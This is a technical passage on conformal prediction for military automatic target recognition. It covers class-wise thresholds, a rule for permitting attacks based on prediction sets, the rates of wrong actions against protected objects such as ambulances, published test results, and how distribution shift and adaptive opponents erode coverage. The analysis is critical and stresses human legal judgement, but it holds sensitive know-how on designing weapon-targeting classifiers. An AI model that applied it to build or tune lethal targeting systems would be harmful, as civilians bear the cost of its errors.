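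The minimum number of calibration cases now applies to each class separately. With a miss rate of 0.05 and fewer than 19 calibration ambulances, every prediction set must include "ambulance". With exactly 19, the long-run coverage for independent images has a standard deviation of about 4.8 percentage points across calibration sets, and about one set in 20 would give ambulances less than 86 per cent coverage. With 100 ambulances, the standard deviation falls to about 2.1 points. Vovk advises against groups smaller than about 100. If ambulances make up 2 per cent of a sensor's images, an engineer who waits for them to turn up needs about 5,000 labelled images to get 100.

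### Thresholds for chosen groups

Coverage may also differ between conditions such as snow, low viewing angles and partly hidden vehicles. These groups overlap, since a half-hidden vehicle may also stand in snow, so plain Mondrian thresholds do not apply. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives each group its own adjustment and sets an image's threshold to the sum of the adjustments for its groups. The adjustments come from quantile regression, which fits a line or surface so that a stated share of the scores lies below it. The fit includes the new image under each trial label, so it treats the new image and the calibration images alike. Coverage is then at least 1 − α in every chosen group, however few calibration images there are.

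Guaranteeing coverage within each group can lengthen the prediction sets for rare groups. If the scores have no ties, a group's coverage can exceed the target by at most the number of groups divided by (n + 1) times the group's share of cases, where n is the number of calibration images. With 1,000 calibration images and ten groups, this limit is about 2 percentage points for a group with half the images and about 20 points for a group with 5 per cent of them. Coverage cannot exceed a 95 per cent target by more than 5 points anyway, so the sets for the smaller group could list every label. A randomised version of the method removes the excess on average. The groups must depend only on the input, so an engineer can ask for coverage in snow but not for coverage of ambulances in snow, because that group depends on the label the system is trying to predict.

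*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) allows overlapping groups that depend on both the input and the label. Its main version guarantees that, with high probability, coverage in each group is within a margin of the target, above or below. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration cases and widens for rare groups. It also contains an unspecified constant, so an engineer could not use it to calculate a minimum coverage for ambulances in snow.

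One test of the method used comments labelled as toxic or not, in 16 overlapping groups defined by toxicity and by the demographic attributes mentioned. With more than 500 calibration comments per group, its coverage came closest to the target on average, of the methods compared. With 250 per group, setting thresholds by class alone did better. In target recognition, it would be hard to collect even a few hundred labelled images per condition for each vehicle that seldom appears on a test range. Somebody also has to define each group beforehand, so coverage can still be poor for ambulances with mud over their markings if nobody lists them as a group.

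### A rule for acting on prediction sets

Suppose the users of the four-class recogniser adopt the rule "act only if the set is non-empty and every label in it is a lawful target". The sets {tank} and {tank, military truck} permit action, while {tank, bus} does not. A bound on mistakes follows from the coverage theorem in four steps:

1. Suppose the object is a bus and the rule permits action.
2. Every label in the set is then either "tank" or "military truck", so the set omits "bus".
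3. The set has therefore missed the true label. The same reasoning applies to ambulances.
4. The chance of a miss is at most α, so the chance that the rule permits action on a protected object is at most α per detection.

An empty set for a bus is also a miss, so the bound would hold even without the requirement that the set be non-empty. The requirement stops the system from acting on an object that resembles none of the known classes.

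This bound counts all detections, including the many that lead to no action. Users are more likely to care about the share of actions that are wrong, and that share can be much larger. With a miss rate of 0.05 and 1,000 detections, the sets may miss the true label 50 times on average. If the rule permits 200 actions, up to 50 of them, a quarter, could be against protected objects. In general, the wrong share can be as high as α divided by the share of detections that lead to action:

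| Actions per 1,000 detections | Wrong actions the bound allows on average | Largest possible wrong share |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 200 | 50 | 25% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 50 | 50 | 100% |

The guarantee per action is weakest for a system that seldom acts. Lowering the miss rate to 0.01 limits the average number of wrong actions to 10 across 1,000 inputs, but this helps less than it seems to, because the sets grow and fewer of them contain only lawful targets. If the number of actions falls from 200 to 40, up to a quarter of them could still be wrong on average.

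These worst cases assume that every miss concerns a protected object and leaves only lawful targets in the set. In the earlier table, 33 of the 50 misses concerned tanks and military trucks. The other 17 were 9 buses and 8 ambulances, so at most 17 of 200 actions, or 8.5 per cent, would have been wrong. Those 17 are still a concern because a confident mistake about a protected object tends to permit action. For example, a recogniser that gives a bus a class score of 0.95 for "tank" will usually produce the set {tank}. Finding out how often this happens requires measurements on labelled targets.

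The bound also applies to each detection separately. If a drone's camera examines the same bus in 20 frames and the system applies the rule each time, the chance that it permits action at least once would be about 64 per cent if misses occurred independently at the full 5 per cent in each frame. Frames of one bus are usually alike, so the real figure might be much lower, but the theorem for single detections does not guarantee that.

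Class-wise thresholds make the bound on the average number of wrong actions proportional to the number of protected objects. If each protected class has a miss rate of 0.05, the chance of action is at most 5 per cent for each bus and ambulance. With 180 buses and 20 ambulances among the 1,000 detections, the average number of wrong actions is at most 10 instead of 50, or 5 per cent of 200 actions. An engineer with at least 99 calibration images of each class could set the miss rate for buses and ambulances at 0.01 and lower that limit to 2.

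Only the thresholds for protected classes matter for this bound, because a wrong action can occur only if the set omits a protected object's label. Vovk describes the same kind of one-sided rule for spam filters. The filter marks a message as spam only if the conformal test rejects "email", which keeps the chance of losing a genuine message at or below the chosen miss rate.

Even with class-wise thresholds, the share of actions that are wrong depends on the mix of classes in front of the sensor. Suppose 950 of 1,000 detections in a town are buses and ambulances and 50 are tanks. A miss rate of 0.05 for each protected class allows 47.5 wrong actions on average, and there can be at most 50 lawful ones, so nearly half of all actions could be wrong. On a road with 950 tanks and 50 buses, the same thresholds allow an average of 2.5 wrong actions.

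### What the label list leaves out

The action bound assumes that the object's true label is one of the recogniser's classes. The four-class recogniser has no label for a fire engine, so no prediction set can contain the right answer. If the calibration set included fire engines in their true proportion, and the engineer counted each as a miss, these misses would use up part of the 5 per cent allowance and the overall bound would still hold. But engineers usually calibrate on vehicles from the listed classes. Exchangeability then fails as soon as a fire engine appears, and the rule could permit action against every one. Thirty fire engines among 1,000 detections could mean thirty wrong actions that neither the overall nor the class-wise bound covers.

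The four class scores always add up to one, so a fire engine, which belongs to none of the classes, may still get 0.90 for "military truck". An unfamiliar object may score poorly under every label and get an empty set, which blocks action, but this is not guaranteed. Adding a class called "other" helps with objects like those in its calibration images. If those images show only cars and tractors, the guarantee for "other" does not extend to fire engines.

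A correct label also does not settle whether an attack is lawful. The rule treats "tank" as a lawful target because somebody listed it before the mission. The label does not show whether the crew is surrendering or whether the tank is a wreck that children are climbing on. A bus may be carrying soldiers, and a military-type truck may be delivering food. Under the law of armed conflict, even an attack on a lawful target is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. That judgement depends on who is nearby, which weapon the attacker would use and what the attack would achieve, none of which the label shows.

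Someone has to decide whether the list of lawful targets fits the place and the moment, find out what the object is doing, and weigh the likely harm to people around it. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether operators still do this when a screen shows a single label. People also choose the miss rate. If a commander accepts a miss rate of 0.05 with one overall threshold, the bound allows, on average, up to 50 actions against protected objects in every 1,000 detections.

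## Tests on target data from a single source

Only measurements on labelled targets can show how large prediction sets are in practice and how often they contain only one vehicle, the wrong one. Few researchers have published such measurements for military targets, so part of the evidence comes from civilian images taken from aircraft, satellites and cars. Researchers usually divide one labelled dataset at random into training, calibration and test cases.

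As in the early test on Boston house prices, the random division makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable. The coverage theorem therefore predicts the average coverage and how much it should vary between divisions. A result far from the prediction suggests a mistake in the software or in how someone applied the method. Because the test cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, a result close to the prediction is no evidence that coverage would hold on a battlefield. The size of the sets and the number of wrong single-label sets are more informative, because the theorem does not predict them.

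### Hypersonic vehicles

The most detailed test on a military target uses flight tracks instead of images. In *Conformal prediction for hypersonic flight vehicle classification*, Xi, Zhuang and Chen (2022) tried to distinguish two types of hypersonic vehicle, CAV-H and CAV-L. They simulated the tracks from equations of motion for a vehicle above a spherical, non-rotating Earth, in air whose density falls exponentially with height.

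They combined the vehicle's longitude, latitude and distance from the Earth's centre at each moment into one number, which turned a 1,000-second track into a single curve. They then reduced each curve to a few numbers that capture the main differences between the curves. They randomly split the tracks 2:1:1 into training, calibration and test sets. Their main recogniser was a support vector machine, the type of classifier used in the first conformal method. It classified 74.71 per cent of the test tracks correctly.

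| Target coverage | Measured coverage | Sets with both labels | Sets with one label | Wrong share of single-label sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.66% | 81.86% | 18.14% | 1.9% |
| 95% | 94.16% | 59.90% | 40.10% | 14.6% |
| 90% | 90.65% | 47.75% | 52.25% | 17.9% |
| 80% | 81.70% | 20.97% | 79.03% | 23.2% |

Xi and colleagues did not report the last column, which is calculated from their other figures. With only two classes, a set with both labels always contains the true one. No set was empty at any of the four levels, so every miss was a single-label set that contained the wrong label. At the 90 per cent target, 9.35 per cent of all tracks were misses and 52.25 per cent had single-label sets, so 17.9 per cent of the single-label sets were wrong (9.35 / 52.25).

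Nearly two in ten single-label sets were wrong at the 90 per cent coverage target, and about one in seven at the 95 per cent target. An operator who took coverage to be the reliability of each single-label set would expect one in ten and one in twenty. Coverage is higher when averaged over all sets because the two-label sets always contain the true label.

The prediction sets separated easier tracks from harder ones. At the 90 per cent target, sets with a single label were right about 82 per cent of the time, while the support vector machine was right 75 per cent of the time across all tracks. At the 99 per cent target, single-label sets were right about 98 per cent of the time, but the system produced them for fewer than one track in five.

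These percentages are based on smaller numbers than the paper's description suggests. Xi and colleagues write that they simulated 2,400 tracks for each vehicle, which would leave 1,200 for testing, but an accuracy of 74.71 per cent fits 449 correct answers out of 601. If so, the 1.9 per cent error at the 99 per cent target comes from only two wrong sets.

The paper's p-values also suggest that each vehicle type had its own threshold. They are all multiples of 1/298 for CAV-H and 1/305 for CAV-L, which implies 297 calibration tracks for CAV-H and 304 for CAV-L. As with the action rule, class-wise thresholds do not limit the share of firm answers that are wrong, because that share also depends on the mix of vehicles.

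The test had about equal numbers of the two types. If nine tracks in ten were CAV-H, and each type kept its test rates at the 90 per cent target, then out of 1,000 tracks, about 84 of the 900 CAV-H tracks and 43 of the 100 CAV-L tracks would get the set {CAV-L}. About two thirds of the {CAV-L} sets would then be wrong, even though coverage for each type would still be about 90 per cent.

One of the paper's sample tracks shows that a wrong answer can have high confidence. The vehicle was a CAV-H, but the p-values were 0.054 for CAV-H and 0.941 for CAV-L. The prediction set therefore contains both labels at the 95 per cent target, but only CAV-L at 90 per cent. The paper defines the "confidence" of each answer as one minus the second-largest p-value, so the confidence in CAV-L would be about 95 per cent for this track.

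Xi and colleagues repeated the test with other recognisers. The results for five of them at the 90 per cent target, with the last column calculated as before, are:

| Recogniser | Accuracy | Coverage | Sets with one label | Wrong share of single-label sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 75.37% | 92.20% | 57.90% | 13.5% |
| Support vector machine | 74.71% | 90.65% | 52.25% | 17.9% |
| Neural network | 72.55% | 92.12% | 46.42% | 17.0% |
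| Naive Bayes | 58.74% | 92.66% | 24.63% | 29.8% |
| Logistic regression | 46.59% | 89.17% | 22.96% | 47.2% |

Coverage was close to 90 per cent for all five, so a buyer who saw only the coverage column could not tell the best recogniser from logistic regression, which was useless. Logistic regression was slightly less accurate than tossing a coin, and nearly half of its single labels were wrong. A recogniser that guessed at random would give much the same result. Half of its single labels would be wrong, so it would have to give a single label on 20 per cent of tracks to miss on 10 per cent of them, assuming no empty sets.

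This calculation works only when there are two classes and no empty sets. With tank, truck, bus and other, a set such as {tank, truck} can also miss the true class, so the overall miss rate divided by the share of single-label sets gives only an upper limit on the share of single-label sets that are wrong. Researchers with the raw results can count the wrong single-label sets directly.

### Radar images and radar tracks

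Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024), in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, also built prediction sets for SAR images, with only a small amount of measured radar data for training and calibration. They used transfer learning, which adapts a network trained on one task or source of data to another. They adjusted the network's confidences to reflect its actual performance, then used them to build the sets. The user chooses how often the sets may miss the true target.

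The abstract omits the target classes, coverage and set sizes, so it is not evidence of how well the method works on SAR. The shortage of measured images also makes the long-run coverage of any one threshold less predictable. The paper also covers open-set problems, in which targets may fall outside the recogniser's class list, but the abstract does not include whether such targets count as misses.

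*Inductive Conformal Prediction Enhanced LSTM-SNN Network* (2024) uses radar to distinguish birds from drones at an airport. Its recogniser combines a long short-term memory network, which processes a sequence step by step, with a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in pulses. The recogniser reports a confidence and a credibility for each identification. Credibility is usually the largest p-value across the labels, and it is low when the radar return looks unusual under every label.

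The abstract gives 98 per cent as an example confidence level, which would need at least 49 calibration cases, but it reports no measured coverage or set sizes. If bird and drone are the only classes and no sets were empty, the share of single-label sets would be enough to repeat the hypersonic calculation. At 98 per cent coverage, 4 per cent of the single labels would be wrong if half of the cases had one, and 20 per cent would be wrong if a tenth did.

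No comparable test on infrared images of military vehicles has come to light.

### Aerial images with few labels

*Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2025) examined classification of aerial photographs of civilian events when labelled images are scarce. The dataset had one frame from each of 759 short drone videos on YouTube. The seven classes were fire, flood, landslide, earthquake damage, traffic collision, construction and ploughing. Each trial used 386 images for training, 261 for calibration and 112 for testing.

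With so few images, Pourkamali-Anaraki took three networks already trained on large photograph collections and retrained only their last layer. He ran 50 trials, each with a new random division. The average coverage and number of labels per set were:

| Network | One minus class score, 80% target | One minus class score, 90% target | APS, 80% target | APS, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 81%, 1.14 labels | 91%, 1.75 labels | 92%, 1.86 labels | 95%, 2.48 labels |
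| DenseNet | 81%, 1.16 labels | 90%, 1.84 labels | 90%, 1.89 labels | 94%, 2.61 labels |
| ResNet | 80%, 1.06 labels | 89%, 1.62 labels | 89%, 1.70 labels | 93%, 2.29 labels |

When the conformal score is one minus the class score, the results match the theorem closely. At the 90 per cent target, coverage varied between trials with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, compared with the 3.4 points expected in theory from random variation in the 261 calibration images and 112 test images. The lowest coverage with MobileNet was 83 per cent, about what one would expect from the worst of 50 trials. The prediction sets were also small, whereas a method that ignored the image would need to include an average of 6.3 of the seven labels to reach 90 per cent coverage.

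The APS coverage is too high. With 261 calibration images and no tied scores, the theorem limits average coverage at the 80 per cent target to about 80.4 per cent, but MobileNet's APS sets reached 92 per cent. The likely cause is an extra label. The paper describes APS as adding classes until their running total reaches the threshold, so the set includes the class that takes the total past it, which the threshold rule would exclude. The extra label prevents empty sets and cannot lower coverage, but it makes the sets larger than the target requires.

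Pourkamali-Anaraki recommends APS and its regularised version where meeting or exceeding the target is critical. The results in the same table suggest a simpler option, which is to keep the plain score and raise the coverage target. This adds about as many labels as switching to APS. With ResNet, the APS sets at the 80 per cent target and the plain-score sets at the 90 per cent target both covered 89 per cent of cases, with 1.70 and 1.62 labels on average. The pairs for the other two networks are nearly as close.

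He also tested temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides the network's raw outputs by one number before turning them into class scores. It usually changed average coverage by one percentage point or less, and never by more than two. It made the APS sets smaller with MobileNet and DenseNet, but with ResNet at the 90 per cent target it enlarged them from 2.29 labels to 2.50. ResNet had been overconfident, so the correction spread its scores over more classes.

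One test image shows a traffic collision in light that resembles flames, and its prediction set was {fire, traffic collision}. A clear picture of a fire got the single label "fire". These are the sets an operator would want, but three chosen images cannot show how often the single labels were right.

### Boxes around detected objects

The tests so far give the recogniser one object at a time. In a wide scene, software must first find the objects. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels it, so it can miss an object or misplace a box as well as choose the wrong label.

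Conformal prediction can enlarge a predicted bounding box so that it contains the whole object at a chosen rate. For each edge, the nonconformity score is how far the true edge lies outside the predicted one. The method uses the calibration objects to set a threshold for each of the four edges, then moves each edge outwards by its threshold. The box misses part of the object if any edge falls short, so engineers usually allow each edge a quarter of the total miss rate.

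In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied conformal prediction to pictures of runways taken on approach. They trained two versions of the YOLO detector on 11,546 synthetic images. For the conformal tests, they used a separate set of 2,315 real and synthetic images, each with one runway. With a target of 70 per cent, between 73.9 and 77.1 per cent of the widened boxes contained the whole runway. Coverage tends to exceed the target because the method allows for the worst case, in which no two edges of a box fail together, and in practice they sometimes do.

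The original detectors scored 96.9 and 98.1 out of 100 on a standard detection measure. When Zouzou and colleagues also required each box to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to 0.8 and 1.3. The boxes had overlapped the runways well but had nearly always cut off an edge. This fault was not apparent from the standard scores, and it is serious because a later stage of the landing system needs the runway's corners. The widening increased the boxes' dimensions by only 11 to 16 per cent on average, but it raised the scores under the stricter rule to between 52.7 and 56.9.

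Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, tested boxes on three collections of road scenes, and boxes together with class labels on one of them. They repeated each test over 100 random divisions, with 80 per cent of the data for calibration and 20 per cent for evaluation:

| Collection | Detected objects | Coverage with fixed margins | Coverage with adapted margins |
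|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 1,589 | 75% | 72% |
| BDD | 37,189 | 74% | 72% |
| CODA | 4,931 | 72% | 70% |

The miss rate in this table was 0.10 for each of the box's four coordinates, which guarantees only 60 per cent coverage for the whole box. Adapted margins are wider for boxes that the detector rates as uncertain and narrower for the rest. They fitted the objects more closely on all three collections, but their coverage was two or three percentage points lower.

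Ries and colleagues tested label sets on KITTI with a target miss rate of 0.01. APS listed an average of 3.46 labels per object and included the correct one in 99.94 per cent of cases. Regularised APS without empty sets listed 1.77 and included the correct one in 99.85 per cent. The detector's top label was already right more than 99 per cent of the time, so listing only that label would have met the target, and the longer lists mainly added wrong labels.

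A guarantee for label and box together is weaker than either alone. With a miss rate of 0.01 for the label and 0.40 for the box, the joint coverage is at least 0.99 × 0.60, or 59.4 per cent, if a correct label does not make a correct box less likely. An operator who wanted both to be right 90 per cent of the time could set each miss rate at 0.05. Each of the box's four coordinates would then have a miss rate of 0.0125, which needs at least 79 calibration objects, or 79 per class if each class has its own margins.

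Ries and colleagues trained the detector on BDD but calibrated and tested it on CODA. The calibration and test objects were therefore still exchangeable, although the paper describes the test as one under distribution shift. The 70 to 72 per cent coverage confirms that the training data need not come from the same source as the calibration and test data. It does not show what would happen if the margins were calibrated on BDD and applied to CODA, which is closer to the situation of a military user who has no labelled images from the place where the system will operate.

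### Missed objects and military use

A wider box helps only if the detector has drawn one. *The Uncertain Object* (Copley, Finlay and Hiett, 2024) deals with both missed objects and badly placed boxes in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The researchers work for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the British Ministry of Defence.

Their motivation was Tyche, a 150-kilogram British military satellite launched in August 2024. It can process images in orbit but has limited bandwidth for sending them down, so software on board could select what to send. They chose a small version of YOLO to suit such a satellite, and trained one model on satellite images at 3.5-metre resolution and another on drone images of objects floating at sea.

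YOLO proposes thousands of boxes per image, each with a score, and discards those below a cutoff. A lower cutoff misses fewer objects but lets through more false boxes. Copley and colleagues chose the cutoff with conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that can limit the average share of objects missed. The average share missed on the calibration images must be slightly below the limit, to allow for the new image. With 99 calibration images and a limit of 30 per cent, for example, it can be at most 29.3 per cent. Like ordinary coverage, the guarantee holds on average and requires exchangeable images.

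Copley and colleagues set the limits on missed objects at 50, 40 and 30 per cent for the satellite images and at 30, 20 and 10 per cent for the drone images. Even the strictest satellite limit would allow the system to miss three objects in ten on average. Some real objects had scores close to zero in both models, so a cutoff low enough to keep them would also admit many false boxes. Copley and colleagues note that missed objects are generally the most serious error in intelligence work, but that too many false alarms frustrate the analyst.

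They also applied conformal margins to the satellite boxes, with a coverage target of 80 per cent. Many boxes hardly changed in size, although the margins can make them much larger if the detector is poor. They suggest using the method in the checks that a model must pass before operational use.

No documented use of conformal prediction in a fielded target recogniser is known, but this British project comes closest. In September 2024, Copley and colleagues listed "Working toward 'operational deployment' of the technique" as future work. They also planned to monitor satellite data for drift, so that engineers would know to retrain a model when new images no longer resembled the old ones.

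## How target data break exchangeability and how far coverage falls

The tests so far shuffled one collection of images before splitting it into calibration and test sets, so both sets came from the same source. In the field, a recogniser calibrated on images from one place and time classifies images from another. Statisticians call any difference between the two sources a distribution shift.

Most of the breaks below make the third line of the coverage proof false, namely that the new image's nonconformity score, under its true label, is equally likely to take any position among the calibration scores. The first line of the proof equates a correct set with a low score for the true label, which assumes that the true label is on the recogniser's list.

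### New angles, sensors and seasons

A vehicle's radar image changes with the viewing direction, because flat plates and corners return strong echoes only at certain angles. Suppose an engineer calibrates on images taken by a drone flying high, and the drone later flies low. The recogniser gives the true labels lower class scores, so the nonconformity scores rise. A new image's score then lands near the top of the sorted list more often than it would under exchangeability. A radar with a different resolution, or a change from summer to snow, can have the same effect.

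Images can change a great deal without reducing coverage if their scores stay the same. Correia and Louizos point out in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) that every kind of shift affects coverage through the distribution of the scores. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives an example in which successive inputs depend strongly on one another, but the model's errors are almost exchangeable because the model has the right form and plenty of data. Similarly, a recogniser that ignored the background would give a truck the same score on grass and on snow.

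In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input does not. A change of season may nearly fit this definition if snowy images become more common but a given snowy image is as likely to show a truck as before. A new radar may change the label probabilities too, because the same pattern of bright spots could come from a truck at one wavelength and a tank at another. This difference matters for corrections that weight the calibration images, because the usual weights assume a covariate shift.

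### Changed class frequencies

Coverage can fall even if every vehicle looks as it did during calibration. In the earlier example, the sets covered 60 per cent of ambulances, which made up 2 per cent of the images, and 95.7 per cent of all other vehicles. On a road near a field hospital, where ambulances make up 20 per cent of the traffic, overall coverage would fall from 95 to 88.6 per cent.

The third line fails here because high scores are more common among ambulances, so the new score is more likely to take one of the top positions. Using a separate threshold for each class prevents this.

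### Vehicles missing from calibration

The proof starts from the true label's score, which does not exist for a vehicle whose type is not on the label list, such as the fire engine in the earlier example. Every prediction set for such a vehicle therefore omits the true label. If 10 per cent of the vehicles encountered in use belong to unlisted types and the sets cover 95 per cent of the rest, overall coverage is 85.5 per cent.

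A new model of a listed type causes a different failure. If all the calibration trucks were of one make, a truck of another make still has a correct label on the list, but its score need not come from the same distribution as theirs, so the third line fails.

Radar engineers call vehicles outside the target list confusers. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) tested whether a recogniser could reject them. The test used ten target classes, three types of confuser that appeared in training without type labels, and other types that appeared only in testing.

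The study's best-performing simple average of 25 networks classified 92 per cent of the known targets correctly when the test contained only those targets. When the test included confusers and the system could reject images, overall accuracy was 74 per cent. Many of the errors were confusers that the system assigned to two of the target classes. The study did not use conformal prediction, but prediction sets start from the same kind of class scores.

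### Repeated views of the same vehicles

Much radar research relies on MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public collection of measured SAR images showing many views of a small number of military vehicles. Randomly dividing these views makes them exchangeable only with other views from the same collection.

An extreme example shows what happens when a new vehicle arrives. An engineer has 100 calibration images of each of ten trucks. The recogniser gives every image of the same truck the same score, but each truck has a different score. For a miss rate of 0.01, the threshold is the 991st smallest of the 1,000 scores, which belongs to the hardest truck.

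If the ten trucks and the new one are exchangeable as vehicles, the new truck has a one in eleven chance of being the hardest of the eleven. The sets therefore cover new trucks about 91 per cent of the time, not 99 per cent. Miss rates of 0.05 and 0.10 select the same threshold, so they give the same coverage. A thousand more images of the ten trucks would not change this coverage. Reaching a miss rate of 0.01 would require at least 99 different trucks.

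The third line fails because the new score can fall into only 11 gaps between blocks of equal scores, instead of any of 1,001 positions. The misses also cluster, because if the new truck is the hardest, every set for it omits "truck", however many frames the drone records. Real scores vary with the viewing angle, so an actual collection is equivalent to somewhere between ten and a thousand independent cases.

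Dependence between neighbouring frames does less harm when new vehicles keep arriving. For predictions that are ranges of numbers, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage approaches the chosen level as the data grow if all the cases have the same distribution, cases far apart in time are nearly independent, and the model's estimates become accurate. Footage from a camera above a busy road might roughly meet the first two conditions. Footage of ten parked trucks does not meet the second, because its last frames show the same vehicles as its first.

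### Simulated images

Measured radar images are expensive because each extra target, viewing angle or operating condition multiplies the number of flights. Engineers therefore simulate images by tracing radar rays bouncing off a 3D model of the vehicle. SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment) pairs simulated images with measured ones. Flynn and colleagues used an extended version, SAMPLE+, which adds targets from MSTAR.

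A standard image network trained only on simulated images correctly identified 43 per cent of the known targets in measured images. Adding 250 other measured images to the training set, the most tried, raised this to 86 per cent. Averaging 25 networks raised accuracy to 92 per cent with those 250 images but lowered it to 35 per cent without them, so more computing did not make up for the missing measurements. The 86 per cent may overstate accuracy on vehicles from elsewhere, because the measured training images came from the same collection as the test images.

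Calibrating on simulated images threatens coverage on measured ones, but training on simulated images does not if the calibration images are measured. Suppose the first network classified 95 per cent of held-out simulated images correctly, a figure that Flynn and colleagues did not measure. With a 90 per cent target and APS without random tie-breaking, a large simulated calibration set would almost certainly give a threshold of zero, so coverage on the measured images would equal the network's accuracy of 43 per cent. The coverage guarantee would still hold for further simulated images, but not for measured ones.

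### Images that a detector or analyst selects

Operators seldom see every image, because a detector passes on only some parts of a scene and an analyst asks for a closer look at only some of those. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 vehicles stand in the open and 100 are partly hidden, and that the prediction sets omit the correct label for 20 of the open vehicles and 30 of the hidden ones. Overall coverage is 95 per cent, but it is only 70 per cent for an analyst who opens only the images of hidden vehicles.

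The third line is true for an image picked at random from all 1,000, but false for one picked because it was difficult. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) warns that coverage among selected cases may be much lower than 1 − α. It examines users who report only "informative" sets, such as those that rule out some labels. The wrong single-label sets in the hypersonic test were an example of this problem.

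If fixed software selects the images by judging each one separately, an engineer can run it on the calibration images too and keep only those that pass. This restores exchangeability among the selected images, provided that the sources match in other respects. An analyst's selection is harder to reproduce on the calibration images because it may depend on the previous day's intelligence reports. Detectors also forward images of sheds and rocks, which have no correct label unless the label list includes one for them.

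### An opponent who adapts

An opponent, unlike the weather, can adapt to the recogniser. If crews notice that vehicles under a certain type of netting escape attack, more of them will use it. Their choice depends on how the recogniser and its threshold behave, so a new vehicle's score no longer comes from the same distribution as the calibration scores. Recalibrating on netted vehicles restores coverage only until the crews change something else.

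*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) studied a digital version of this contest on four collections of small images. An adversarial attack changes each pixel slightly, in the direction that most increases the network's error. Qian and Xing set a coverage target of 90 per cent, then attacked the calibration images at one strength and the test images at a range of strengths. Coverage fell as the test attack grew stronger and rose when they used a stronger attack in calibration.

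Each calibration attack strength kept coverage between 88 and 92 per cent over a range of test attack strengths. A stronger calibration attack moved this range upwards. Qian and Xing's theory predicts that the range's width stays the same, but they report that it grew in the experiments.

The approach requires a fair guess at the type and strength of the attack. Pixel changes have a natural limit in such an experiment, but changes a crew makes with paint, branches and sheet metal have no comparable limit. However, the digital attack uses the network's internal calculations, which a crew would not normally have.

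### A limit on the loss

The size of a shift can be expressed as the total variation distance between two distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of outcomes. It is zero if the distributions are identical and one if they have no outcomes in common. Let d be the distance between the distribution of true-label scores in the calibration source and the distribution of such scores in use. For the ordinary method without weights,

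coverage in use ≥ 1 − α − d.

The argument assumes that the new image is independent of the calibration images, and that these are exchangeable with further images from their own source:

1. For any fixed threshold, coverage is the share of true-label scores at or below it.
2. "At or below the threshold" is one particular set of scores, so its share in use differs from its share in the calibration source by at most d.
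3. This is true for every threshold, so it is also true on average over all the thresholds that calibration might produce.
4. The average coverage for new cases from the calibration source is at least 1 − α, by the coverage theorem. Average coverage in use is therefore at least 1 − α − d.

For a small example, let the true-label score take only four values:

| Score | Share in calibration source | Share in use | Difference |
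|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 50% | 30% | −20 points |
| 0.30 | 27% | 37% | +10 points |
| 0.60 | 15% | 9% | −6 points |
| 0.90 | 8% | 24% | +16 points |

For a table like this, the total variation distance is the sum of the positive differences, 10 + 16 = 26 points. With a target miss rate of 0.10 and a very large calibration set, the threshold is 0.60. The resulting prediction sets cover 92 per cent of cases from the calibration source, slightly above the 90 per cent target because of ties. They cover 76 per cent of cases in use, where the bound guarantees only 64 per cent.

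The bound is loose because total variation counts every difference between the two distributions, including those that cannot affect a threshold rule. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, obtain bounds from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance instead. This distance, which is enough for threshold sets, is the largest gap between the two distributions in the share of scores at or below any one value. In the table, these shares are 50, 77 and 92 per cent for the calibration source and 30, 67 and 76 per cent in use. The largest gap is 20 points, so coverage in use is at least 70 per cent.

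Neither distance has a direction. Swapping the two middle columns of the table would leave both distances unchanged, but coverage would not fall below the target. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* notes that, without further assumptions, nobody can determine in advance whether a shift will lower or raise coverage.

The possible loss of coverage adds to the miss rate, so it matters most when the allowed miss rate is low. A distance of 5 points could raise a miss rate of 10 per cent to 15, which is 1.5 times as many misses, or a miss rate of 1 per cent to 6, which is six times as many.

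*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* gives a more general bound that allows for dependence and for calibration cases from different sources. The bound uses the total variation distance between the lists of scores before and after the new case is swapped with each calibration case in turn. Coverage can fall by at most the sum of these distances divided by n + 1. For independent cases, this limit is at most about twice the average distance between a calibration case and the new one.

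Slow drift can add up. Suppose the images are independent and the distance from the new image grows by 0.01 percentage points with each step back in time. The oldest of 1,000 calibration images is then 10 points away, and the bound allows coverage to fall by as much as 10 points.

For the ten trucks, the general bound allows coverage to fall to zero, although the true average is 91 per cent. Swapping a frame of an old truck with a frame of the new one puts a different score into a block of equal scores, which could never happen in the original order. Each distance in the bound is therefore one.

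### Why the distance is unknown in the field

The coverage bound depends on the distribution of true-label scores in the field, but the true labels of new battlefield images are unknown. A random sample of labelled field images would make the bound largely unnecessary, because one could use the sample to measure coverage directly or to calibrate.

Even with labels, the total variation distance is difficult to estimate. Two samples of finely graded scores may have no value in common, which would make them look completely different even if they came from the same source. Correia and Louizos call estimating this distance impractical without knowing the underlying densities. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is easier to estimate from samples, but it still needs many. With 100 independent labelled field images and no shift, it would exceed about 14 points by chance one time in 20.

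Adding calibration images from the old source does not reduce the distance either, because it only gives a more precise estimate of that source's distribution. Paul and Kuchibhotla themselves call the practical value of such corrections for conformal prediction "debatable".

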